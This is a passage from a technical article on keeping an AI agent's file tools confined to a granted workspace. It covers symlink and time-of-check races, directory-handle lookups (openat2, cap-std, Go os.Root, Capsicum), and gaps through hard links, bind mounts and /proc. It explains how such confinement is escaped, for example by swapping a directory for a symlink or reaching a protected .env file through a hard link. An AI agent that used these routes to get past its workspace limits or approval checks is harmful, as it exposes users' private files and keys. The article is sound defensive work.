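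In CVE-2025-53109, a symlink inside an allowed directory could give access to files outside it (GitHub Advisory Database, *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m*, 2025). Cymulate, the security company whose researcher Elad Beber reported both flaws, traces this one to faulty error handling, which caused the server to check the directory containing the symlink instead of the file it pointed to. That directory was allowed, so the request passed. The todo.txt example goes wrong in much the same way, though a tool that creates files sometimes has a good reason to check the parent directory.

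GitHub rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 (high severity). NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists an upgrade as the remedy for the symlink flaw and links to the patch without describing the change. Under the older version numbers, GitHub lists 0.6.3 as fixed, while NVD lists 0.6.4. Both list 2025.7.1 as fixed, so anyone still running the server should have at least that version.

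Miggo's analysis also lists a symlink race in the server. Unlike a wrong comparison, a race can cause a tool to open the wrong file even after it has checked the path correctly.

### Between the check and the opening

Suppose Ana also has a private directory, /home/ana/tax, which contains its own notes.txt. Her agent asks for docs/notes.txt, and the tool uses the realpath check:

```
time   file tool                                 another program

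 1     realpath("docs/notes.txt") returns
       /home/ana/proj/docs/notes.txt
 2     the path is inside proj: accept
 3                                               moves docs aside and puts a

symlink to /home/ana/tax

in its place
 4     open("/home/ana/proj/docs/notes.txt")
       opens /home/ana/tax/notes.txt
```

The tool's check at step 2 was correct. But realpath returned only a string of names, and at step 4 the kernel looked up each name again in a directory tree that had changed. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. Git makes the same change if Ana switches to a branch where docs is a symlink.

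The flag O_NOFOLLOW makes open() fail if the last name in the path is a symlink. It doesn't help here, because notes.txt is an ordinary file and the symlink is docs, earlier in the path. For directories that other programs may change, the MCP toolkit recommends either this flag or the operating system's own path-confinement features. Only the confinement features would stop the swap in the timeline.

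An early version of Commey's broker had this flaw. It opened the resolved path with O_NOFOLLOW, but a process left running by a script could still replace a directory after the check. The finished system looks up each name from a handle on the directory before it, and it prevents scripts from starting other processes. The swap succeeded in all 10 trials with both defences removed, and in none with either one in place.

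Neil considers validating the path sufficient when no attacker can change the local filesystem. A web service that reads files from a fixed directory may meet this condition. An agent usually doesn't, since it writes to the workspace itself, runs programs there and unpacks archives that may contain symlinks. Neil also describes a variant of the race that occurs within a single call, when someone moves a directory while open() is still resolving the path.

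### Making the attacker win fifteen races

Unix programmers have known about this race since the 1980s from setuid programs. A setuid program runs with the privileges of its owner, often the superuser, no matter who starts it. A setuid printing program can read every file on the system but should print only files that its user could read. Since 1979, Unix has had a call, access(), that reports whether the user who started the program may open a given path. The program calls access(), then open(), and in between the user can change what the path refers to. The file tool checks a file's location rather than the user's permission to read it, but it leaves the same gap between checking the path and opening it.

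Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, name a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger as the standard work on the subject. Bishop and Dilger analysed a flaw in the terminal program xterm and showed how to find such races in source code. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply to Dean and Hu with the same title, report that Bishop and Dilger's tool looked for sequences of file operations whose arguments were written identically. It could therefore miss a race if the program stored the path under two variable names. A later study with a different tool found 41 filesystem races in one release of Red Hat Linux.

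Dean and Hu began by proving that no sequence of checks can repair these races with certainty without changing the kernel. The proof assumes that every check works on the path, that no checking call also returns a descriptor, and that the attacker can win every race. Such an attacker can put a permitted file at the path before each check and replace it with a forbidden one afterwards. Every check examines the permitted file and passes. Every other operation reaches the same forbidden file, so the program finds no inconsistency, however many checks it makes. The proof also applies to the file tool if it checks the path in one call and opens it in another.

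Their remedy gives up the assumption that the attacker always wins. The program checks and opens the file as usual, then goes through k extra rounds. In each round, it checks the path again, opens it again, and compares inode numbers to confirm that it got the same file as before. A successful attacker must show the permitted file to every check and the same forbidden file to every open, so the path has to change between each pair of neighbouring calls:

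```
calls made by the program:     2(k + 1)  =  2k + 2
gaps between the calls:        2k + 1
attacker's chance of success:  about p^(2k+1)
```

Here p is the chance of winning one race. Dean and Hu suggested k = 7, which means 16 calls and 15 races. The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance of winning one race | Chance of winning all 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000000000001 (10⁻¹⁵) |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 |
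| 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |

Dean and Hu had measured low values of p. With no extra rounds, their attack program succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a single-processor FreeBSD machine and once in 1.5 million on Linux. On a two-processor Solaris machine, where the attacker and the victim could run at the same time, it succeeded 117,573 times in a million. Even at that rate, about 0.118, the probability of winning all 15 races is only about 10⁻¹⁴.

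The formula treats the races as independent, which Dean and Hu called "obviously not realistic". They worried most about an attacker who could stay in step with the program and win every race. In a test where the program paused predictably after each call, their attack succeeded nearly every time, even with several extra rounds. When they randomised the pauses, the attack's success rate on Linux fell from 43% with one extra round to 0.55% with five, so they recommended random delays.

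### How Borisov and colleagues won them

Borisov and colleagues raised p almost to 1 by supplying paths that took the kernel a long time to resolve because it had to read many directories from disk. While the program waited for the disk, the attacker's process had time to change the path. Random delays didn't disrupt the attacker's timing, because each lookup left traces in the filesystem that the attacker could use to detect when the next call had begun.

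The table lists their results against the unmodified scheme. The last column is calculated from the success rate, assuming every race in a trial was independent and equally hard.

| System | Extra rounds (k) | Races | Successes in 100 trials | Implied chance per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 7 | 15 | 92 | 0.994 |
| Linux | 7 | 15 | 98 | 0.999 |
| Solaris | 7 | 15 | 100 | near 1 |
| Linux | 100 | 201 | 22 | 0.992 |
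| Solaris | 100 | 201 | 83 | 0.999 |
| FreeBSD | 100 | 201 | 100 | near 1 |
| Linux | 1,000 | 2,001 | 83 | 0.9999 |

On Linux, the attack succeeded more often against 1,000 extra rounds than against 100. Borisov and colleagues had used much slower paths in the 1,000-round test, which shows how much control the attacker had over p. They also tried a variant in which the program chose at random whether to check or open next, so that the attacker couldn't know the order in advance. With k = 100, the attack still succeeded in 19 to 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system.

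These rates come from machines with 2005-era spinning disks and would probably differ on a laptop with solid-state storage. But today's laptops have several processor cores, and Dean and Hu's measurements show that a second processor makes the basic race much easier to win.

### Why repetition is no substitute for binding

Dean and Hu compared their extra rounds to the bits of a cryptographic key, each of which multiplies the attacker's work. The defender chooses the exponent in p^(2k+1), but the comparison fails because the attacker can influence p, the chance of winning a race. That chance depends on how long a lookup takes, what else the machine is doing and what the attacker can observe, and someone who can write to the directory influences all of these. By contrast, an attacker who guesses a random key bit is right half the time and can't improve on that.

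An attacker can also try more than once. At Dean and Hu's two-processor rate, a single check fails after eight or nine attempts on average, and a long session includes far more tool calls than that. Repeating the check lowers the rate of violations but doesn't establish the containment property, which allows no violations. The resulting rate also depends on the attacker's methods, which the designer has to guess.

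Dean and Hu's scheme works only if opening a file twice has the same effect as opening it once. This excludes a call that must create a new file and fail if the file already exists, and file tools make such calls when they write.

Repeating a check makes sense when a long delay has made the first result out of date. Pydantic's tools can pause to let a person review a proposed change, and they resolve and check the path again afterwards. This catches a directory that Ana moved while reading the diff. Pydantic claims only that the second check keeps the time between checking the path and using it as short as it would have been without the pause.

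To close the window, the check and the use must concern the same object. For setuid programs, Borisov and colleagues recommend starting a child process that permanently gives up the extra privileges, opens the file and passes the descriptor back. The kernel checks the user's permission as part of opening the file, so the program doesn't rely on an earlier check that may be out of date. The program then uses the descriptor and never looks up the path again. On their Linux machine, this took 135 microseconds, compared with 393 for the scheme with 100 extra rounds.

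Ana's file tool can't copy the method directly, because it has no identity other than hers to switch to. It could open the file and check what the descriptor refers to before reading, but opening the file may already have created or emptied one outside proj. The tool needs a lookup that starts from an open handle on proj and applies the limit at every step, so that the kernel never reaches an object outside proj.

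## Opening files through a directory handle

The system call openat() takes a directory handle and a path, and looks up the path from that directory. A file tool can open /home/ana/proj once at the start of the session and pass the handle with every later request. When Ana's agent asks for docs/notes.txt, the kernel starts from the directory itself, so nobody can redirect the lookup by changing what the name /home/ana/proj refers to.

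However, openat() fixes only the starting point. It ignores the handle if the path is absolute, and it follows ".." and symlinks out of the directory just as open() does. To keep the lookup inside proj, the tool or the kernel has to apply the limit at every step. The tool can do this on most Unix systems by passing openat() one name at a time. On newer Linux and FreeBSD kernels, it can have the kernel apply the limit within a single call. Either way, the tool gets a descriptor for the object it reached and never looks up the path again.

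### One name at a time

The Rust library cap-std replaces the language's usual file functions with ones that require a directory handle, and it includes a portable version of this method. In outline, the code in Docs.rs' *cap-primitives 4.0.1* works as follows:

```
base  = handle on proj          # directory to search next
stack = empty                   # directories above base
work  = the names in the path

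while work is not empty:
    name = first name in work (remove it)
    if name is "/":  refuse                 # absolute path
    if name is ".":  continue
    if name is "..":
        if stack is empty:  refuse          # would leave proj
        base = pop(stack)
        continue
    h = openat(base, name, O_NOFOLLOW)
    if that failed because name is a symlink:
        if too many symlinks so far:  refuse
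        put the names in the symlink's target at the front of work
    else:
        push(stack, base)
        base = h
return base
```

O_NOFOLLOW applies only to the last name in a path, but here each call receives a single name. The tool opens the final name with the access the request needs, such as reading or writing, and opens the earlier names only as directories to search.

When the tool reaches a symlink, it reads the stored path and adds the names in that path to its list, then processes them in the same loop as the names the model supplied. The limit on the number of symlinks keeps the tool from running forever when two links point to each other.

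Suppose proj also contains drafts/plan.txt, and Ana has made docs/plan.txt a symlink to ../drafts/plan.txt. A request for docs/plan.txt succeeds:

| Name | What the tool finds or does | Base | Stack | Names left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs | a directory | docs | proj | plan.txt |
| plan.txt | a symlink to ../drafts/plan.txt | docs | proj | .., drafts, plan.txt |
| .. | takes proj from the stack | proj | empty | drafts, plan.txt |
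| drafts | a directory | drafts | proj | plan.txt |
| plan.txt | an ordinary file, which it opens | – | – | none |

A request for docs/latest, the symlink to ../../.secrets, fails:

| Name | What the tool finds or does | Base | Stack | Names left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs | a directory | docs | proj | latest |
| latest | a symlink to ../../.secrets | docs | proj | .., .., .secrets |
| .. | takes proj from the stack | proj | empty | .., .secrets |
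| .. | finds the stack empty and refuses | – | – | – |

The tool never looks up the name .secrets, so it can't open the private file even briefly. The same rule handles the dangling symlink docs/todo.txt, which led a tool based on realpath to create a file in Ana's home directory. The portable method reads the link's target, ../../todo.txt, and refuses at the second "..", whether or not the target exists.

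The method also defeats the swap from the earlier timeline, in which another program replaces docs with a symlink to /home/ana/tax. If the swap happens before the tool opens docs, the tool finds a symlink with an absolute target and refuses to follow it. If it happens afterwards, the tool already has a handle on the original docs directory and opens the original notes.txt. An attacker could also change a symlink's target just before the tool reads it, but this doesn't help, because the new target goes through the same loop.

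### Why a rename makes ".." dangerous

The stack may look like an unnecessary complication, since the kernel can find a directory's parent itself. But a directory's parent changes when somebody moves the directory. Suppose docs contains a directory called old, and the agent asks for docs/old/../../.secrets. The path goes down two levels and up two, so it should refer to a file called .secrets in proj, which doesn't exist. If the tool asked the kernel for each "..", the following could happen:

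```
file tool                                another program

opens docs, then old

moves old from docs to proj
asks for the parent of old:  proj
asks for the parent of proj: /home/ana
opens .secrets in /home/ana
```

Each result the kernel returns is correct at the time, but the lookup escapes because the tool entered old at one depth and left it at another. With the stack, the tool goes back through the directories it came through, docs and then proj, and looks for .secrets in proj. Because the tool doesn't get the parent from the kernel, it skips the kernel's usual permission check, so the Rust code checks separately that the user may search the directory.

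Go's standard library solves the problem without a stack. Its os.Root type represents an open directory and confines file operations to the tree below it. When the code in Go (2024) reaches a "..", it deletes that name and the one before it from the path, then starts again from the root handle. It has already opened the earlier name and replaced any symlink there with its target, so the deletion avoids the flaw of simplifying the path before the lookup.

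Restarting uses fewer descriptors but repeats work, and a long path with many ".." could make the tool open directories thousands of times. Go stops a lookup that exceeds both 255 steps and 8 restarts, and follows at most 8 symlinks. Even so, Neil warns that these operations can be much slower than ordinary ones on paths with many directories, and suggests simplifying the path first if speed matters. Simplifying can change which file the path refers to, but the lookup still stays inside the root because os.Root checks every step.

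### Asking the kernel to apply the limit

Linux 5.6 added a system call, openat2(), that resolves the whole path under restrictions the caller chooses. In outline, the tool makes one call:

```
how.flags   = O_RDONLY
how.resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
fd = openat2(proj, "docs/notes.txt", how)
```

*Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019) explains that Linux needed a new call because openat() ignores flags it doesn't recognise. If a program had passed openat() a flag to keep the lookup inside a directory, an older kernel would have ignored the flag and opened the file anyway. openat2() returns an error when it receives an unknown flag.

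According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, these restrictions apply to every name in the path:

- RESOLVE_BENEATH makes the lookup fail if any step leaves the starting directory. It rejects absolute paths and absolute symlinks, including those that lead back into the directory.
- RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the starting directory as the root of the filesystem. An absolute path starts there, and ".." at the top stays at the top.
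- RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS makes the lookup fail at any symlink.
- RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS makes the lookup fail at a magic link, an entry that looks like a symlink but takes the kernel straight to an object, without resolving a path. Most magic links are in /proc, a directory where Linux presents information about running processes. For example, /proc contains a magic link for each open descriptor of each process.

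RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT currently block magic links too, but the manual says that this may change and recommends requesting the restriction explicitly. The restriction matters most when the granted directory contains a /proc, as a container's root directory usually does, because a magic link there may lead to an object outside the container.

If RESOLVE_BENEATH detects an escape, the call fails with the error code EXDEV. The usual text for this code is "Invalid cross-device link", because Unix introduced it for a different problem. openat2() also returns EXDEV when a lookup would cross a mount point and the caller has forbidden that. The usual text will probably confuse the model, so a tool message such as "This path leaves the workspace" would be more helpful. A forbidden symlink or magic link produces ELOOP, and its usual text, "Too many levels of symbolic links", is equally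 misleading.

EAGAIN means that the kernel could not verify that a ".." had stayed inside the directory. At each "..", the kernel checks whether any program has renamed or mounted something since the lookup began, rather than keeping a stack of handles as the Rust library does. If so, it stops, because one of the directories on the path may have moved. A harmless rename elsewhere on the machine can also cause EAGAIN, so the tool should try again. An attacker who keeps renaming directories could make every attempt fail, so the tool should limit its retries and then report an error. It should not fall back to an ordinary open(), because that would let the attacker disable the protection.

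According to Docs.rs' *cap-primitives 0.16.1*, cap-std uses openat2() on Linux when the kernel supports it and falls back to the portable method when it doesn't. Sarai (2019) presented the call to kernel developers in the message *openat2(2)*, where he also announced libpathrs, a library for C programs with a similar fallback.

### What to do with symlinks

A tool can refuse all symlinks, follow those that stay inside the workspace, or reinterpret their targets as if the workspace were the whole filesystem. All three policies keep the lookup in proj, but they differ in which of Ana's files still work. The table shows what happens when docs contains a symlink to each of these targets:

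| Target of the symlink | Refuse all | Follow inside | Reinterpret under proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ../drafts/plan.txt | refuses | opens the plan | opens the plan |
| /home/ana/proj/docs/notes.txt | refuses | refuses | looks for proj/home/ana/proj/docs/notes.txt |
| ../../.secrets | refuses | refuses | looks for proj/.secrets |
| /data/prices.csv | refuses | refuses | looks for proj/data/prices.csv |

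Refusing all symlinks is the easiest policy to reason about, but it also causes the most breakage. Linux man-pages warn that users rely widely on symlinks and that a program can suddenly fail if a software update turns part of a path into one. The policy causes no problems in a project without symlinks.

RESOLVE_BENEATH, os.Root and cap-std follow a symlink only if it stays inside the directory. They reject absolute symlinks, even ones to files in the workspace, because the lookup would have to leave proj and restart from the filesystem root. They also reject links to data that Ana deliberately keeps elsewhere. In both cases the tool returns an error, so Ana can replace the absolute link with a relative one or grant access to the other directory.

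Reinterpreting link targets suits container images, the file trees from which containers start, because an image has its own /etc and /usr and its absolute links refer to those directories. Sarai's main reason for RESOLVE_IN_ROOT was container runtimes, which were resolving such links in their own code while a possibly malicious container could change the tree. In Rust, the RootDir type in Docs.rs' *Crate cap_std_ext* behaves the same way.

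The links in Ana's project refer to her real filesystem, so reinterpreting them can silently produce the wrong result. If the agent writes to docs/todo.txt, which is the symlink to ../../todo.txt, the tool creates /home/ana/proj/todo.txt and reports success. But when Ana opens docs/todo.txt, her editor looks for /home/ana/todo.txt and doesn't find it. For a coding agent, following links inside the workspace is usually the better default, because the failures it causes are visible.

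Commey combined two policies in ZTAC. The broker first resolves the whole path, following symlinks, and checks that the result is in the workspace. It then walks the resolved path with O_NOFOLLOW and refuses any symlink it meets. The resolved path should contain no symlinks, so finding one means something has changed since the check. The broker can accept even absolute links into the workspace this way, but a harmless change at the wrong moment makes the request fail.

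### Whether other paths stay open

A handle limits only the operations that use it. Whether the process can also open files by ordinary paths depends on the system that provides the handle.

| Mechanism | What applies the limit | Symlinks | Can the same process still open other paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum's capability mode | FreeBSD kernel, for the whole process | inside only | No |
| FreeBSD's O_RESOLVE_BENEATH | Kernel, for calls with the flag | inside only | Yes, by leaving out the flag |
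| Go's os.Root | Standard library | inside only, relative links | Yes, with os.Open |
| Rust's cap-std | Library, with kernel help where available | inside only, relative links | Yes, with std::fs |
| WASI preopened directories | WebAssembly runtime | depends on the runtime | No for the program, yes for the runtime |

Capsicum is a set of capability features in FreeBSD, and the path restrictions in Linux descend from it through several unsuccessful proposals. A process enters capability mode with a call it can't reverse. The kernel then refuses to open files for it by absolute path or relative to the current directory, and the same restriction applies to any programs it starts. The process can still use its existing descriptors and open files below its directory handles. Capability mode therefore removes the ambient authority that makes an ordinary descriptor insufficient for confinement.

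Capsicum also lets a program reduce the rights attached to a descriptor. If a harness limits its handle on docs to reading, files opened through that handle in capability mode are also read-only. This comes close to the "weak" capabilities in EROS.

A complete harness would probably not work in capability mode, because the programs it starts look up their libraries and settings by absolute path. A designer can instead put the file tools in a small separate process. That process opens proj, closes any private descriptors it has inherited, enters capability mode, and only then accepts requests from the model.

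According to Linux man-pages, FreeBSD's O_RESOLVE_BENEATH applies to individual calls and is functionally equivalent to Linux's RESOLVE_BENEATH. FreeBSD 13 introduced it to replace O_BENEATH, which had a bug that made it "effectively insecure". The Linux manual describes the Linux flags as a way for trusted programs to handle untrusted paths. They therefore protect Ana from a compromised model but not from a compromised runtime, which can leave them out.

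The same is true of the language libraries. The cap-std documentation (Docs.rs, *cap-std 0.1.0*) states that the library "is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code". Its developer, sunfishcode, explains on a blog that code can still use Rust's standard file functions, and that the library protects programs whose paths come from untrusted input. Because cap-std has no global state, a developer can convert one part of a program without changing the rest, which makes the library practical to add to an existing harness.

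cap-std does make it easier to see where a program uses ambient authority. The first directory handle has to come from an ordinary path, and in the current version, the program must pass a value of a special type, AmbientAuthority, to open it. Docs.rs' *cap_std* describes this value as a sign that the user has explicitly opted in. A reviewer can search for the few places that create one and check that the model can't influence the paths there. The same caution applies to Go, where the function that opens a root follows symlinks in the directory's name. If an attacker can choose that directory, the later checks confine the tool to the wrong tree.

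WASI is a system interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. The runtime opens certain directories in advance and gives the program handles to them. Every path lookup starts from one of these handles, and the program has no call for opening an absolute path on the host. If Ana's file tool ran this way, even malicious code in it could ask only for paths relative to proj.

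However, the runtime is an ordinary process with Ana's authority, so confinement depends on how it handles paths. Neil notes that not all WASI implementations fully support filesystem sandboxing. Even a mature implementation can have bugs, such as the sandbox escape in the Wasmtime runtime that RustSec reported in *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026).

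The programming language can also limit a designer's choices. Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript outside the browser, has no equivalent of openat() in its file interface. Neil points out that this leaves os.Root open to symlink races when a developer compiles a Go program to run there. A harness written in JavaScript has the same problem with its file tools, and needs a native extension or a separate helper process to use handles.

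All of these mechanisms control where the lookup goes, but they don't ensure that every object they find is safe to open. For example, os.Root doesn't block mounts, device files or the special files in /proc, according to its documentation (Go, 2024).

### Writing a file safely

A tool can change an existing file by emptying it and writing the new contents. If the tool crashes halfway, the file is left incomplete, and another program that reads it during the write may see only part of the text. A safer method uses a temporary file:

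```
dir = handle on the directory that will hold the file
tmp = openat(dir, random name, create, fail if the name exists)
write the new contents to tmp and flush them to disk
renameat(dir, random name, dir, "notes.txt")
```

The tool gets `dir` by walking to the file's parent directory. Like openat(), renameat() takes directory handles, so the tool doesn't look up the parent again. The kernel replaces the entry notes.txt in one step, so a program that opens the file gets either the complete old version or the complete new one.

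This method, which ZTAC uses to write files, also protects against a symlink that appears at the last moment. Suppose somebody replaces notes.txt with a symlink to .secrets just before the rename. An ordinary open for writing would follow the link and could overwrite the private file, but renameat() replaces the link itself and leaves .secrets unchanged.

The result is a new file with a new inode number, so the tool has to copy the old file's permission bits, or a script may no longer be executable. A program that had the old file open keeps reading the old contents. If Ana had deliberately made docs/plan.txt a symlink to the plan in drafts, the rename would replace the link with an ordinary file and leave the original plan unchanged. To preserve the link, the tool must follow it first and replace the file in drafts, as ZTAC does by resolving the path before it writes.

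os.Root deletes files and creates directories the same way. It walks to the parent directory, then performs the operation on the final name, relative to the parent's handle. A move needs two handles, one for each parent directory. For these operations, the containment property applies to the directories whose entries change, which are the same directories the tool holds open.

os.Root doesn't check where a new symlink points, so an agent with a tool for creating symlinks could make one in docs that leads to .secrets. The agent's own file tools wouldn't follow the link, but Ana's editor or backup program would.

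### Checking which file the tool reached

Keeping file access inside the workspace is not enough if different files there have different rules. ZTAC requires approval before the agent reads .env but not before it reads docs/notes.txt. Suppose another program moves .env to docs/notes.txt after the broker has accepted a request for the notes. The walk finds no symlink and never leaves proj, but it opens inode 512, which holds the passwords.

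ZTAC therefore records the file's device and inode numbers when it applies the rules. After the walk, it compares them with those of the file it opened, and the read fails if they differ. The second set of numbers comes from the open descriptor, so the broker reads from the same file it compared.

An inode number identifies a file only while the file exists. If somebody deletes notes.txt, the filesystem may give its number to a new file, and the comparison would then pass for the wrong file. A tool can prevent this by keeping a descriptor for the original file open until the comparison, which stops the filesystem from reusing the number. The comparison also doesn't detect changes to the contents. If another program copies the passwords into notes.txt without replacing the file, the numbers stay the same.

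Writes are harder to tie to a particular file. ZTAC compares the existing directory entry with the one it authorized and then calls renameat() to replace it. Between these two system calls, another program could put a different file at that name. The write would still go to the right directory, so the containment property would hold, but it could destroy a file that the policy protects or that Ana had just saved. Commey considers the two calls equivalent to one atomic step only if, as ZTAC requires, the broker handles one request at a time and no program that the agent started is still running.

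### ZTAC's directory-swap trials

Commey tested the walk and the ban on process creation against the directory swap that had worked on an early version of his broker. He ran ten trials in each of four configurations:

| Walk through directory handles | Ban on process creation | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | 10 of 10 |
| removed | in place | 0 of 10 |
| in place | removed | 0 of 10 |
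| in place | in place | 0 of 10 |

The first row confirms that the attack works, so the zeros in the other rows are evidence that the defenses stop it. The ban prevents a script from leaving behind a process to carry out the swap, but it doesn't restrict programs that ZTAC didn't start, such as Ana's editor. The walk allows the swap but prevents the broker from following the new symlink, whichever program created it.

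Ten trials are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works one time in five would still fail all ten trials about 11% of the time. The design of the walk is a better reason to trust it, because the broker never follows a symlink during the walk and the attacker therefore has no race to win. The trials covered only directory swaps during reads, not the gap between the two system calls in a write.

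The ban is a practical problem because many development tools start other programs. ZTAC completed four of the seven workflows Commey tried, and the failures included a build that launches a subprocess. A designer might therefore want to keep the walk and drop the ban. Reads would still stay inside the workspace and reach the authorized file. Writes would still stay in the right directory, but a background process could change which file they replace.

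### When the directory moves

A handle refers to the same directory even after the directory moves. Suppose Ana moves proj to /home/ana/archive/proj during a session and puts a fresh copy of the project at /home/ana/proj. On Linux or macOS, the agent's tools continue to read and edit the archived version, because their handle still refers to it. If she instead deletes proj and creates a new directory with the same name, the tools fail. On Windows, an open os.Root handle prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory until the program closes it.

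None of this violates the containment property, which defines G as the directory, not its path. But Ana may think of her grant as "whatever is in /home/ana/proj", and she may move a project to the archive to keep the agent out of it. The move doesn't revoke the agent's access. To revoke it, she has to make the harness close the handle.

A similar problem arises if Ana moves docs out of the workspace after the tool has opened it. RESOLVE_BENEATH doesn't prevent this either, because the kernel checks for renames only when it reaches a ".." in the path. These methods therefore satisfy the weaker version of the property, in which each directory must be in the workspace when the tool enters it.

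The difference lasts a fraction of a second for a single lookup, but it can last for hours if a tool keeps a handle on docs between calls to save time. Starting every call from the handle on proj avoids this, because the tool then finds docs only if docs is still in proj. At the start of each call, the harness can also compare the device and inode numbers of /home/ana/proj with those of its handle. If they differ, it should stop and ask Ana which of the two directories she means.

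## Hard links, mounts and special files

A lookup that never leaves proj can still open something Ana wouldn't consider part of her project. The containment property allows access to every object with an entry in the tree. If docs contains a hard link to /home/ana/.secrets, the private file is in R(G, t), and a tool that reads it still satisfies the property.

Go's documentation for os.Root lists several such cases. Its methods "do not prohibit traversal of filesystem boundaries, Linux bind mounts, /proc special files", and they don't block device files. Neil explains that os.Root defends against things an ordinary user can create, such as symlinks, but not those that require superuser privileges, such as bind mounts. However, ordinary users can also create hard links and named pipes, which os.Root opens even though they aren't on the list.

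### A second name for the passwords

Suppose Ana's harness asks for approval before the agent reads .env. The passwords are in inode 512, which also has the name docs/settings.txt. When the agent requests that name, every check described so far passes:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the path relative and free of ".."? | yes |
| Does realpath lead somewhere else? | no, because settings.txt isn't a symlink |
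| Does the approval rule match the resolved path? | no, because it names .env |
| Does the walk stay inside proj? | yes |
| Is the opened file the one that the rules allowed? | yes, both times it is inode 512 |

The tool then returns the passwords without asking Ana. The file's metadata, which fstat() reports for an open descriptor, contains the only warning:

```
name                  inode    links
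.env                    512        2
docs/settings.txt       512        2
docs/notes.txt          530        1
```

The kernel uses this link count to determine when to free the file's data. A count of 2 means another name exists, but most filesystems don't record in the inode what it is. To find it, the harness has to search for other entries with inode number 512 on the same device. If it finds both names in proj, it can apply the stricter rule. If it finds only one, the other is outside the workspace, possibly in a directory that Ana can't read. Searching a large tree is slow, and another program can add a link before the search finishes.

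When a file has more than one hard link, ZTAC's broker holds the read for review instead of searching for the file's other names. Commey reasons that name-based rules can't be trusted while those names are unknown. In his tests, a hard link to .env got past both the tool allowlist and the version with a command sandbox, while ZTAC held the request.

Programs that the broker starts are harder to handle because they open files themselves. ZTAC's sandbox for these programs matches paths, so in an early version a script could read .env through an existing hard link without approval. The sandbox can't pause a script to ask a reviewer, so the broker now refuses to start any program while any regular file in the workspace has more than one link. The sandbox also prevents scripts from creating new links to protected files, because it treats linking as a write to the original file, and any rule that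 restricts reading a file also denies programs permission to write it. The broker's check doesn't cover links that Ana's own programs add after the scan.

This policy blocks a lot of harmless work. When someone clones a repository from a local path, git normally hard-links the object files in .git instead of copying them. Git doesn't modify these files after creating them, so sharing them is safe, but ZTAC won't run even the project's tests in such a clone. Cloning with `--no-hardlinks` avoids the problem. The package manager pnpm also hard-links packages from a shared store, so a JavaScript project can contain thousands of hard-linked files. The scan also takes longer as the workspace grows.

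Whether writing to docs/settings.txt also changes .env depends on how the tool writes. If it empties the file and writes new contents, .env changes too. If it writes a temporary file and renames it over docs/settings.txt, that name gets a new inode and .env keeps the old contents. Replacing the file protects an outside file from changes, but it also separates two names that Ana may have linked on purpose. *GhostApproval and the Symlink Trust Boundary* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex CLI's sandbox preserves the usual behaviour of hard links the user made beforehand and refuses to create new ones that escape the workspace. This keeps Ana's arrangement working, but the filesystem doesn't record who made a link. Git can't store hard links, so a cloned repository won't bring any from its author, but a tar archive can.

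Two personal AI assistants had workspace checks that missed hard links. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's optional workspace-only mode could follow hard links to files outside the workspace in versions before 2026.2.25. The links allowed reading and changing those files, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026). OpenClaw's fix makes its read, write, edit and patch tools reject a path that ends at a hard-linked file. GCVE's *GHSA-2M67-CXXQ-C3H8* (2026) describes the same gap in ZeptoClaw before version 0.7.6, where hard links passed the path-prefix and symlink checks. The advisory rates the hard-link flaw medium, below the symlink and race flaws it also reports, partly because it considers exploitation less likely.

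OpenClaw's file library, *fs-safe*, now has a setting that rejects hard links. Rejecting them is simpler than asking for approval and doesn't depend on a reviewer, but it also stops the agent from reading harmless linked files.

### Directories mounted inside the workspace

A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place in the tree. Suppose an administrator or Ana's container configuration bind-mounts /home/ana/tax at proj/data. A tool that walks to data/notes.txt finds an ordinary directory and file, with no symlink or ".." on the way, and opens one of her tax notes.

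Comparing device numbers detects an external drive, but not this mount, because tax and proj are on the same filesystem. On recent Linux kernels, a tool can instead compare mount IDs, which statx() reports. openat2() can also refuse the crossing during the lookup:

```
how.resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
              | RESOLVE_NO_XDEV
```

According to the Linux man-pages, RESOLVE_NO_XDEV requires the whole path to be on the same mount as the directory handle, and it treats bind mounts like any others. The table shows what it adds:

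| Path | RESOLVE_BENEATH alone | With RESOLVE_NO_XDEV |
|---|---|---|
| docs/notes.txt | opens | opens |
| data/prices.csv, on an external drive | opens | fails with EXDEV |
| data/notes.txt, through a bind mount of tax | opens | fails with EXDEV |
| docs/settings.txt, a hard link to .env | opens | opens |

The flag also blocks the drive that Ana deliberately mounted at proj/data. Containers often receive datasets and caches as bind mounts, so an agent in one may lose access to files it needs. The manual recommends making the flag configurable unless a program uses it for a specific security purpose, because a software update can add a bind mount to a path that used to work.

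A harness can keep the flag and still provide the drive by opening proj/data as a separate grant at the start of the session. Lookups through the resulting handle begin on the drive's mount, so they don't cross a mount boundary. The harness then has a list of the mounts Ana chose, and anything mounted later stays out of reach.

The restriction has to apply to every tool that accepts a path, including tools people may not think of as file tools. GitLab's *GHSA-cfp9-w5v9-3q4h* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's image tool could read files from mounted directories outside the workspace that the other file tools would reject, and lists version 2026.3.2 as fixed. A related advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-q6qf-4p5j-r25g* (2026), reports that the tool could also send those images to the companies that run the vision models.

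### Entries that are not stored files

Linux generates the contents of /proc when a program reads them. /proc/self/environ looks like an ordinary file but contains the environment variables that the reading process started with, which often include a harness's API keys. RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS blocks the magic links in /proc but not environ. RESOLVE_NO_XDEV blocks both, because /proc is a separate mount.

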